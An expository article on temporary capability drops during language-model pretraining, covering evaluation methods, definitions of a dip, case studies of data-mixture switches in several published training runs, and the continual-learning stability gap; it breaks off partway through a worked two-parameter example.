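# Temporary capability drops during language-model pretraining and the role of the data mixture

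## What a temporary capability drop is and how it is observed

A temporary capability drop, or dip, is a fall in a language model's benchmark score that begins partway through pretraining and later reverses. Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus and acquires most of its knowledge. Developers test the model at intervals during this stage. Scores mostly rise over a whole run, as developers expect, but occasionally a score falls by several points, stays low for billions of tokens and then recovers.

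### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training software computes the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An optimiser then shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of tokens a model has trained on is the number of steps times the batch size. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a 3.7-billion-parameter model trained for 1.1 million steps on batches of 19.9 million tokens, or 21.9 trillion tokens in all. Tokens are a better unit than steps for comparing runs because batch sizes differ; the largest model in the same family, for example, used 33.6 million tokens per step.

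A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, which developers can test later. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps but usually kept only one per 5,000 steps for evaluation. For the 3.7-billion-parameter model, 5,000 steps is about 100 billion tokens. A shorter dip can begin and end between two evaluated checkpoints and go unnoticed.

The data mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source, such as web text, code or mathematics. Many developers change it during a run, often to put better or more specialised text towards the end. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) trained on five successive mixtures over 15 trillion tokens, with switches at 5, 9, 12 and 13.5 trillion.

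The learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each step, changes too. Two schedules are common, and both start with a warmup in which the rate climbs from near zero to a peak. Under a cosine schedule it then falls along half a cosine wave, for which *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(t - T_{\text{warmup}})}{T - T_{\text{warmup}}}\right)$$

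Here *t* is the step number and *T* is the total number of steps in the run. Halfway between the end of warmup and the end of the run, the learning rate is midway between its maximum and minimum. Because *T* is in the formula, developers must choose the run's length before they start. Training past the end of the curve gives a worse result than planning the longer run from the start, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025).

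A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids the problem. The learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and drops only in a final phase, the cooldown. Developers can start the cooldown from any checkpoint in the stable phase. It is also a convenient time to bring in better data, but changing the data and the learning rate together makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. The Tamil-first model in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) had 43.5 billion tokens of stable training and 6.5 billion of decay. When its developers began lowering the learning rate, they also switched the data mixture and doubled the length of text the model processes at once. The training loss dropped, but they say the loss curve does not show how much each change contributed.

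### How evaluators score a checkpoint

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so evaluators phrase their tests as text to continue. For a multiple-choice question they usually do not ask the model to write anything. They take the question *x* and each possible answer $a_i$, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

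$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

The question counts as correct if the right answer gets the highest total. Every extra token lowers the total, which favours short answers, so some evaluators divide it by the number of characters in the answer. The question's format also matters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares a cloze format with a lettered one. In the cloze format, the model scores the full text of each answer without seeing the alternatives. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the alternatives and the model scores only the letters A, B, C and D, so it must also match each answer to its label. The cloze format worked better for tracking the paper's 2-billion-parameter models, while the lettered format became more competitive for larger models.

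Other benchmarks require the model to write out an answer, which a program compares with a reference or, for code, runs. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so the output is always the same. With random sampling the output varies, and evaluators average over several attempts. An answer in the wrong format usually counts as wrong even if its content is right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason why likelihood scoring is more common during pretraining and exact matching of written answers is standard later. Evaluators can show the model what they want by placing solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting ("5-shot" means five examples).

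Scores need to be compared with chance. Blind guessing on questions with four options gives 25% accuracy, and evaluators often rescale scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. They compute (*y* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *y* is the score and *b* is the chance level. An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.20. If accuracy then falls to 35%, the model has lost five percentage points, which is a third of its above-chance accuracy.

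### Why the loss can fall along with the score

Held-out loss is next-token prediction error on a fixed sample of text that developers keep out of training. It can fall at the same time as a benchmark score, so a falling loss does not prove that the benchmark drop is an illusion. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model answers a four-option question. At one checkpoint it gives 0.30 to the right answer and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 to the wrong ones, so the question scores 1. At a later checkpoint it gives 0.40 to the right answer, but 0.45 to one wrong answer and 0.05 to each of the others. The loss on the right answer has improved from 1.20 to 0.92, but the question now scores 0.

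*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely performance on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, tracks training compute. For about 90% of the questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, a step towards calculating accuracy, reduced the share of questions above that threshold to 40%. The score depends heavily on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers, and the loss on the right answer carries little information about them.

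Averaging the loss over a held-out sample can also hide a drop. Suppose mathematics makes up 5% of the sample. If the loss on mathematics rises by 0.10 while the loss on everything else falls by 0.02, the overall loss still falls by 0.014, even though scores on a mathematics benchmark may well drop.

Held-out loss can also rise while accuracy improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained a conventional 1-billion-parameter model on the same 1.5 billion tokens 64 times. Its held-out loss eventually rose, and both right and wrong answers became less probable, but the gap between them kept widening and accuracy kept improving.

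### Two definitions of a dip

The first definition compares a run with its own past. Let *s*(*t*) be the score after *t* tokens, and let *B* be the best smoothed score before the fall, where smoothing means averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints. Then

$$\text{depth} = B - \min_t s(t), \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{return}} - t_{\text{fall}}$$

where the minimum covers the stretch between the fall and the return, $t_{\text{fall}}$ is the first token count at which the score is clearly below *B*, and $t_{\text{return}}$ is the first later count at which it is back at *B*. "Clearly" needs a number, for instance twice the usual scatter between neighbouring checkpoints. The smoothing is there because the single best reading of a run is partly luck, and next to a lucky peak the ordinary checkpoints that follow look like a decline. The minimum has the mirror-image fault. The lowest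 of many noisy readings is partly bad luck, so the formula somewhat overstates the depth unless one smooths the trough too.

How well anyone can identify a temporary drop depends on how often they evaluated the model. In the first stage of mid-training (a late stretch on more carefully chosen data), the 3.7-billion-parameter model of *K2-Horizon* lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores had risen above their earlier levels. The drops are far larger than ordinary variation in scores, but they appear at only one evaluated checkpoint, so they could have lasted for any length of time up to the interval between the evaluated checkpoints on either side.

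The second definition is stricter and compares the run with where it would otherwise have been. Developers start a control run from the same checkpoint, leave the suspected cause unchanged, and measure the gap *c*(*t*) − *s*(*t*), where *c*(*t*) is the control's score at the same token count. The dip ends only when that gap closes. Invented numbers show how far apart the two definitions can be:

| Tokens since the change (billions) | Changed run | Control run | Gap |
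|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| 60 | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| 100 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 140 | 62 | 64 | 2 |

The changed run's score fell 6 points below its earlier level and returned to that level after 100 billion tokens. It was still 3 points behind the control then, and 2 points behind at the end of the table. A model can regain its old score simply because training continues, yet still score lower than it would have without the change.

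To isolate the effect of the mixture, the control run must differ only in its data mixture. Between the two pretraining phases of its largest model, the K2 Team changed the mixture, discarded the optimiser's accumulated state and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. A control that continued phase 1 unchanged would differ from phase 2 in all three. The control would need the same optimiser reset and the same learning-rate warm-up, on the old data.

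The gap between two models at a single checkpoint can also be misleading. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models trained first on artificial data with baselines that were not, at equal step counts. One 500-million-parameter model that started on artificial data scored 2.93 points above its baseline on BLiMP, a grammar test, at step 10,000, but averaged 0.28 points below it over six checkpoints from step 5,000 on.

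### Spikes, lasting regressions and noise

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss when optimisation becomes unstable. It shows in a different measurement from a dip, and usually on a much shorter timescale. *K2-Horizon* defines it by comparing the loss $y_t$ at each step with the median $m_t$ of a trailing window that spans 1% of the run:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\;\text{MAD}_t}$$

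MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of typical scatter, and the constant puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the first phase of the largest model, half of the spikes on the path to the final weights lasted four steps or fewer, about 134 million tokens. The 28-point drop in the smaller model came without a matching spike, according to the K2 Team. (The published plot shows the loss only at the evaluated checkpoints, which is too coarse to reveal a spike of four steps.)

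A lasting regression is a fall without a recovery. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, followed the Pythia models, a public series with saved checkpoints, over 300 billion tokens of training. The 12-billion-parameter model got worse on 8 of 12 tasks while its general performance stayed high. In one of these tasks, the model must end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and a model that knows the quotation better is more likely to finish it the usual way. Michaelov and Bergen picked tasks on which larger models already did worse, so their result can't be used to estimate how common regressions are. While a score is still falling, nobody can know whether the drop will be temporary or lasting, and if training ends before any recovery, the question stays unanswered. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that in its developers' experience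 a declining score typically points to a fault in the data and seldom reverses.

Scores also always vary randomly between checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the final *n* scores divided by their mean.

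The scatter can be larger than this. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that answers to individual questions switched between right and wrong long after early training. Larger models were not reliably steadier. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, multiple-choice accuracy averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 points for the average over all task categories. A three-point drop would therefore be ordinary for multiple-choice accuracy but unusual for the overall average. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints before testing them steadied the scores, and *MaP* (2025) reports the same for curves that otherwise showed sharp drops and surges late in training. Some of the scatter is sampling error, because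 a benchmark has a limited number of questions.

### Candidate explanations

A dip in a score has four possible kinds of explanation. First, a change in the data mixture may shift the weights towards the new text and weaken older skills. In *CRYSTAL*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for a fall from about 71 to 67 on the HellaSwag benchmark after they raised the share of code. The score later recovered. Second, the learning rate may be responsible, because a high rate makes the weights oscillate and, as *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues, hides progress that appears when the rate is lowered. Third, skills may form at different times, and a skill that is still forming may disturb one that already worked. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) investigates the order in which skills form across several model families.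 Fourth, the measurement may be at fault while the model is fine. For this reason, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling 2.0 models, treats instability in the evaluation separately from instability in the weights.

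## Records of training runs in which the data mixture changed

Some developers publish benchmark curves and the token counts at which they changed the data, so readers can check whether scores began to fall at one of those changes. The clearest case is Crystal, a 2024 model of about 7 billion parameters that Tao and colleagues built for both English and code. They released its data, training code, logs and more than a hundred checkpoints.

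### The Crystal run

Crystal's training had two main phases, followed by an experimental adaptation phase meant to improve its Python and web programming.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Adaptation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (billions) | 345 | 927 | about 100 |
| Share of code | about 5% | 63% | about 90% |
| Steps | 79,721 | 214,387 | 27,590 |
| Learning rate, highest to lowest | 0.012 to 0.00866 | 0.00878 to 0.00014 | 0.002 to 0.0002 |
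| HellaSwag at the end (10-shot) | 71.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 |
| MMLU at the end (5-shot) | 25.7 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval at the end | 7.4 | 23.9 | 28.4 |

HellaSwag asks which ending best continues a short everyday passage, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and HumanEval is a set of Python problems. The intermediate checkpoints show that the HellaSwag score dropped from about 71 to 67 within the first 1,000 steps of Phase 2 and took about 70% of the phase to recover. The end-of-phase scores alone would suggest a steady rise through the two main phases.

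Each step used 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 4.33 million tokens. The fall therefore took about 4.3 billion tokens and the recovery about 650 billion, roughly 150 times as long. Tao and colleagues call the recovery swift in their introduction, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Natural language made up 37% of Phase 2, so the model had read about 240 billion tokens of it by the time HellaSwag recovered, almost three-quarters as much as in all of Phase 1.

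Random variation between checkpoints is unlikely to explain the drop, because most of the curves rose smoothly within each phase and most of the other benchmarks fell at the same point. The benchmarks that fell included ARC Challenge and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

The learning rate is an unlikely cause too. It was 0.00866 at the end of Phase 1 and peaked at 0.00878 in Phase 2, a difference of 1.4%. On average it fell by 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ per step in Phase 1 and 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2, so it followed nearly the same straight line through both phases. The only break is an 86-step warm-up at the start of Phase 2, which lasted less than 0.4 billion tokens. Crystal is unusually informative because its learning rate stayed nearly continuous when the data changed, whereas most developers change both at the same boundary.

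The data is the remaining explanation, as Tao and colleagues concluded, but it changed in two ways. They raised the share of code from 5% to 63% and introduced fill-in-the-middle formatting in Phase 2. This method cuts a document into three pieces and moves the middle one to the end, so that the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. If the reordering reached the English text as well as the code, it could have lowered scores on a test of how passages continue. The increase in code is the much larger change and the more likely cause, but the log isn't enough to separate the two effects.

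Tao and colleagues suggest repeating Phase 2 without any code to find out whether code caused the rise in MMLU. This control run would also show how much of the HellaSwag drop came from code, provided it kept the fill-in-the-middle formatting and the learning-rate schedule. They didn't do the run, citing the cost of full-scale comparisons.

The recovery is harder to explain than the fall. By the time the HellaSwag score returned to its old level, the model had trained on much more English and had had a long time to adapt to the new mixture. The learning rate had also fallen to about a third of its Phase 2 peak, if the decline was linear, and lowering the rate tends to raise scores by itself. A control run on the Phase 1 mixture would probably have scored above 71 by then, so the dip relative to that run may have lasted longer or never ended.

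Training loss can't be used to tell whether a model's English got worse when the share of code in the mixture increased. Code is full of brackets, digits and other predictable symbols, so a mixture with more code has a lower loss per token regardless of any change in the model's English.

MMLU, by contrast, fluctuated around the chance level of 25% throughout Phase 1, so it had no room to fall, and then climbed to 48.4 in Phase 2. Tao and colleagues suspect that a helpful interaction between code and language caused the gain. They considered contamination (test questions in the training data) but point out that comparable models trained on the same or similar data showed no such gain. The improvement may also simply reflect the additional 927 billion tokens of training in Phase 2. At the other extreme, TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, ended Phase 2 with a score 2.5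 points below its Phase 1 score.

In the adaptation phase, most natural-language scores fell again. HellaSwag fell 2.4 points and ARC Easy 3.4, while MMLU held steady and HumanEval rose 4.5. Tao and colleagues suggest that the sudden cut in natural-language data, from 37% to about 9% of the mixture, caused the drops. This time the learning rate is a serious alternative explanation, because it rose from 0.00014 to 0.002 when this phase began.

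Training then stopped after about 100 billion tokens, with the scores still down. The HellaSwag score had taken over six times as many tokens to recover in Phase 2, so the scores might also have recovered in a longer adaptation phase. The phase brought little benefit. After instruction fine-tuning, the version without it scored 34.1 on HumanEval, compared with 33.3 for the version with it. On HellaSwag, the version without it was 3.4 points ahead.

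### Switches with little visible harm

Marin, an open project that documents its mistakes along with its models, changed the data mixture of an 8-billion-parameter model three times. Its developers made these changes without advance planning, in response to data shortages and shifts in available computing time.

| Tokens (trillions) | Main data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2.7 | 93% DCLM web text, 6% code, 1% mathematical text | 0.001, with short periodic decays |
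| 2.7–3.78 | the same | 0.0017 |
| 3.78–4.78 | 68% higher-quality DCLM, with papers, mathematics and reference text | falling to 0.00017 |
| 4.78–11.1 | Nemotron-CC web text, with some code | back to 0.0017 |
| 11.1–12.75 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources | falling to 0.000017 |

At 4.78 trillion tokens, the developers switched the main source of text to Nemotron-CC and re-warmed the learning rate tenfold. Making both changes at once looked risky, and the developers expected a large jump in the loss. They spread the changes over 2,000 steps, about 25 billion tokens, during which the model trained on a blend of the old and new sources, each weighted roughly by its size. The loss did jump, but it soon settled slightly below its level from before the cooldown, when the learning rate had also been 0.0017.

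Two differences from Crystal may explain why Marin's change of mixture went so smoothly. Both of Marin's mixtures consisted mostly of English web text, so most of the data stayed the same in kind. The blend also made the change gradual, as Tao and colleagues recommended in hindsight. Marin didn't test either explanation.

The evidence is also weaker than Crystal's, because the Marin record includes the loss across the switch but no benchmark scores. Loss and benchmark scores can change differently, and the losses before and after the switch come from different text. Testing the saved checkpoints might not show whether capability dropped either. The developers kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps, or about 250 billion tokens at this stage. A dip as long as Crystal's would span at least two checkpoints, but one confined to the 25-billion-token transition could fall between them.

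A mixture change can also raise scores. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained three French and English models on successive mixtures. At 1.5 trillion tokens, when the smallest model's scores were levelling off, they replaced its mixture of web and other high-quality text with a very similar one. The new mixture differed mainly by including a small amount of instruction-like data (less than 2%), mostly tasks and questions with their answers. The average score over seven benchmarks immediately jumped close to its final level. The learning rate stayed at 0.0001 across the switch, so it can't explain the jump.

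The 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving at 1.8 trillion tokens, and the same change of data, again at a constant learning rate, got it improving again. This case is slightly less convincing than the first. Godey and colleagues changed the data because scores had stalled, and part of any stall may be chance variation that would have passed anyway. Chance is a less likely explanation for an immediate jump than for a gradual rise.

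Such a small addition probably didn't teach the model much about the world. More plausibly, the model got better at the format of the tests. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) offers this kind of explanation for a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the model's scores rose sharply at the very start of a training stage and then stayed flat, which the team interprets as a change in behaviour or output style rather than new knowledge. Later changes to Gaperon's data mixture fit this explanation. Raising the instruction-like share to about 20% near the end of training increased the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average only from 66.9 to 67.1.

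These averages could hide a dip in a single benchmark. If HellaSwag alone fell by four points, as it did in Crystal, an average over seven benchmarks would fall by less than 0.6 points. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained an intermediate checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model further on a mixture that contained benchmark test questions. This variant averaged 70.1, three points more than its sibling without the test questions, but on the French version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 56.7 against the sibling's 71.9.

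### Dips between the stages of K2-V2

*K2-V2* describes a model that went through four stages of mid-training after about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining. The stages used 1,769, 590, 229 and 131 billion tokens, each with its own mixture of web text, code, books and synthetic reasoning. The scores at the end of each stage include several temporary drops.

| Benchmark | Pretraining | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
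|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 35.9 | 75.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (4 people) | 4.8 | 44.9 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 92.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 43.9 | 55.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| HellaSwag | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K, standard prompt | 68.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K, reasoning prompt | 78.1 | 60.7 | 67.9 | 93.6 | 92.5 |

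The two largest drops are on Countdown and on GSM8K with the reasoning prompt, and the model later recovered from both. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The Countdown score fell by 17 points over stage 3 and more than doubled over stage 4. The developers averaged it over 64 evaluation runs, so luck in sampling the answers can't explain the fall. The table gives scores only for the end of each stage, so the dip could have lasted up to 360 billion tokens, the combined length of stages 3 and 4. The 3.5-point drop on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is weaker evidence because it amounts to only seven of the benchmark's 198 questions.

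The learning rate was constant from stage 2 onwards, so it didn't cause the Countdown drop. The mixture might have, but the developers also doubled the length of text the model processes at once, from 65,536 to 131,072 tokens, and raised the base frequency of its position encoding, which represents word order, tenfold. A general weakening of reasoning is unlikely, because the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, more than doubled over the same stage. In stage 4, the Countdown score rose by 40 points while the AIME score fell by six. The developers attributed the AIME decline to a shortage of good reasoning data at the longest text lengths, where they relied mainly on code and books.

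The GSM8K drop depended on the prompt. When the model was prompted to reason before answering, the score fell by 17 points in stage 1 and passed its old level only at the end of stage 3, so the dip could have lasted for more than 2 trillion tokens. With the standard prompt, the same checkpoints improved by 8 points in stage 1 and kept improving in stage 2. *K2-V2* attributes the instability to the mathematical data in each stage and to changes in the model's output format, which caused errors when software extracted the answers. A mixture change can therefore lower a score by changing how the model writes its answers, even if its mathematics is as good as before.

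The HellaSwag score fell slowly by 1.8 points over 2.7 trillion tokens of mid-training and never recovered. The decline had no clear connection to any one stage boundary. Readers can't closely check the stage 2 boundary in the published curves because the developers missed the first four evaluations after the switch.

### Adding images and audio to Apertus

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic change of data, made in training the successor to the Apertus models from the previous section. Training continued from the finished text-only models on a mixture that added tokenized images and audio. In the first stage, text made up only 41% of the 8-billion-parameter model's 806 billion tokens, and its scores on text benchmarks fell by about two points. The scores recovered by the second stage, which had 2.8 trillion tokens,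 two-thirds of them text.

A combined loss can hide a decline on one type of data. During the first stage of this run, the loss on text rose slowly while the combined loss over text, images and audio stayed stable. The combined loss then dropped at the start of the second stage because the developers had stopped training the model to predict image and audio tokens. The average now covered text alone, so the drop didn't reflect an improvement in the model.

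Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in text loss mainly to re-warming the learning rate, since they had started from checkpoints that had already finished a cooldown. The mixture seems to have contributed too. In their smaller experiments, text loss crept up when text and other tokens were mixed, but not when either made up almost all of the data.

The 70-billion-parameter model had a much smaller rise, and the paper concludes that a larger model can absorb new kinds of data with less disruption. That may well be right, but the two models also had different mixtures. Text made up 75% of the larger model's first stage, against 41% for the smaller model, and the larger model's first stage was half as long. The larger share of familiar data could have produced the same result even if model size had no effect.

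### Changes that nobody planned

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus run was a second attempt. In the first, the training corpus was scattered across team members' personal directories, and the launch scripts found only part of it. The mixture silently lacked its high-quality English web text, mathematics and code. The peak learning rate was also twice the original model's. Text performance deteriorated. The text loss eventually recovered but the benchmark scores did not, and Xu and colleagues discarded the run.

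Because the two faults occurred together, the record can't show how much damage each one did. But missing data would explain rather well why the loss recovered while the scores were low. A model can become good at predicting the text it still receives while getting no training on mathematics and code.

A mixture can also drift during a run without anyone editing it. Near the end of the 70-billion-parameter model's cooldown, some of the smaller datasets ran out. When one source is exhausted, the others have to fill its place. If source *k* had a share $w_k$ of the mixture and the rest keep their relative proportions, the share of every other source *i* becomes

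$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{1 - w_k}$$

If the mathematics data runs out in a hypothetical mixture of 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, web text rises to 66.7% and code to 33.3%. The settings file still lists 10% mathematics, so developers have to count the tokens the model actually receives from each source to notice the change.

In the Apertus run, the loss rose slightly as the mixture shifted. Xu and colleagues don't link any particular benchmark drop to the shift, and a fault in converting checkpoints for evaluation had separately lowered some scores. The run is good evidence that exhausted datasets can affect the loss, but weak evidence that they cause benchmark drops.

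The training text can change while each source's share of the mixture stays fixed. In its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin describes a cooldown from step 160,000 to step 192,000. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the developers had changed nothing. They suspected the order of the training data because the loss on held-out text was unaffected, and it should have moved too if the model had deteriorated.

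Their software had shuffled each dataset with the formula

$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N$$

where *x* is a position in the training order, *p*(*x*) is the item that goes there, *N* is the number of items, and *a* shares no factor with *N*. Every item appears exactly once, but the quality of the shuffle depends on *a*. Take *N* = 1,000 and *b* = 0. If *a* is 387, the first four items are 0, 387, 774 and 161, which are well scattered. If *a* is 3, they are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The model then reads the file nearly in its stored order, and if similar documents lie next to each other, it trains on long runs of similar text.

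The developers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a better shuffling method and the same learning-rate schedule. The shift didn't return. The repeat was close to a control run, but the developers also replaced the mathematical data, partly because the old set contained test questions, and later added Python code, so the rise in the benchmark average from 63.0 to 65.2 can't be credited to the shuffle. Marin writes that the loss never recovered in the original run, but only about 2,000 steps (67 billion tokens) of the cooldown were left. Crystal's HellaSwag score was still far from recovery that soon after its switch.

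### Dating a drop and finding its cause

Frequent checkpoints let researchers establish when a drop began, how deep it was and which benchmarks it affected. In this respect, the 65-billion-parameter K2 Diamond is about as well documented as any large model. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes 360 checkpoints from a main stage of 1.4 trillion tokens and 20 more from a final stage of 69 billion. That is one every 3.5 to 4 billion tokens, often enough to catch a fall as fast as Crystal's, although the team has published only a third of the main-stage checkpoints. The team also released the exact sequence of training data and kept the proportions of the sources nearly constant between checkpoints, so a drifting mixture would be an unlikely cause of a drop in the middle of the main stage.

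However, the same records would be of little use for finding the cause of a drop at the boundary between the two stages. The share of mathematics rose there from 1% to 40% and that of code from about 10% to 30%. The learning rate also rose, from 0.000015 to 0.0001, the sequence length increased from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and the developers changed the position encoding. Any of these changes could lower a score, and more frequent checkpoints wouldn't separate their effects because all the changes begin at the same step.

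Most of the other switches have the same problem to some degree:

| Switch | Learning rate at the switch | Other changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal, Phase 1 to Phase 2 | nearly continuous | fill-in-the-middle formatting |
| Crystal, Phase 2 to adaptation | up about fifteenfold | none reported |
| Marin 8B, to Nemotron-CC | up tenfold | none reported |
| Gaperon 1.5B, at 1.5 trillion tokens | unchanged | none reported |
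| K2-V2, stage 2 to stage 3 | unchanged | text length, position encoding |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, first stage | back up to its peak | text length, new optimiser state, new kinds of token |
| K2 Diamond, main to final stage | up nearly sevenfold | text length, position encoding |

In the three rows where the learning rate barely moved, scores went in different directions. Crystal's scores on language benchmarks fell, Gaperon's average jumped, and K2-V2's score fell on one reasoning test and doubled on another. Changing the mixture evidently doesn't always cause a dip. How much the mixture changes and how closely the new text matches the benchmark seem to matter a lot, though three runs are too few to tell how much.

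Even a drop that begins exactly when the mixture changes may have another cause. Earlier in the 32-billion-parameter run, Marin added a normalisation step to the model's attention layers to stop a series of loss spikes. The pretraining mixture stayed the same, but the loss rose at once and took about 10 billion tokens to recover. If the developers had also introduced new data at that step, the log would have looked like that of a model adjusting to a new mixture. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a second run from the same checkpoint, with the new attention layers and the old data.

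## Experiments that change the data during training

Control runs are usually too expensive for developers of large models, so many experiments that change the data during training come from continual learning, the study of how a neural network can learn new material without losing what it learned before. A network often forgets old skills soon after the data changes and then relearns them, even if it keeps seeing old data.

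### The discovery of the stability gap

Researchers in continual learning divide training into tasks, each with its own data, and used to test a network only at the end of each task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every training step instead. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly or fully recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap.

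Most of De Lange and colleagues' networks used experience replay, which stores a small sample of old examples and puts some of them into every batch. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each. For each earlier task, they recorded the lowest accuracy since the network had learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5%, although the average accuracy at the end of training was 32.9%. When they tested only every 1,000 steps, the minimums averaged 3.6%, because less frequent testing missed the lowest points.

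They also varied how different the tasks were, and found that less similar tasks caused much deeper temporary losses in accuracy but only slightly larger lasting ones. A network learned to read handwritten digits in three tasks, and each new task rotated the images further by a fixed angle. When they increased the angle from 10 to 80 degrees, the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%, while the final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points.

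### Why a network forgets before it relearns

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient, the vector of slopes that the optimiser follows downhill, into two parts:

$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{plasticity}} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{stability}}$$

The plasticity gradient comes from the new data, the stability gradient comes from the replayed old data, and α sets their relative weight. When the new task begins, the network is already near a minimum of the old loss, so the stability gradient is almost zero and barely affects the first updates. The loss on the new data is high and steep, so the plasticity gradient determines where the weights move. This raises the old loss and enlarges the stability gradient, which then begins to counteract the change. Replay therefore preserves old skills at least partly by letting the network relearn them.

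The same reasoning applies to methods that penalise changes to important weights instead of storing old examples. The penalty grows with the squared distance from the old weights, so its slope is zero until the weights have moved. De Lange and colleagues found gaps with these methods too.

Their account fits the results for gradient episodic memory less well. This method corrects any update that conflicts with stored examples from earlier tasks. The corrections were substantial right after the new tasks began, yet the gap was larger than with ordinary replay. De Lange and colleagues leave open why this happened.

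### A two-parameter illustration

A made-up example with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows the mechanism in full. It is an illustration and doesn't model any real network. Let the losses be

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$$

and let training on the new data start at *x* = *y* = 0, where the old loss is zero. The point *x* = 1, *y* = −1 makes both losses zero, so the two datasets are fully compatible.

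Suppose that 37% of the data is old, which was the share of natural language in Crystal's second phase. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that time *t* replaces the step count), the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.37(x+y) - 0.63(x-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -0.37(x+y)$$

At the start, *x* + *y* = 0, so *y* doesn't move at all, and *x* heads straight for 1. The solution is

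$$x + y = 0.648\left(e^{-0.199t} - e^{-1.171t}\right)$$

The fast exponential determines how quickly the old loss rises, and the slow one determines how quickly it recovers. The old loss peaks at 0.07 near *t* = 1.8 and doesn't fall below 0.001 until about *t* = 13. Recovery is slow because *y* must fall for *x* to approach 1 without raising the old loss. Only the old data lower *y*, and their effect weakens as the old loss shrinks.

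| Share of old data | Highest old loss | Time of the peak | Old loss back below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.7 | 12 |
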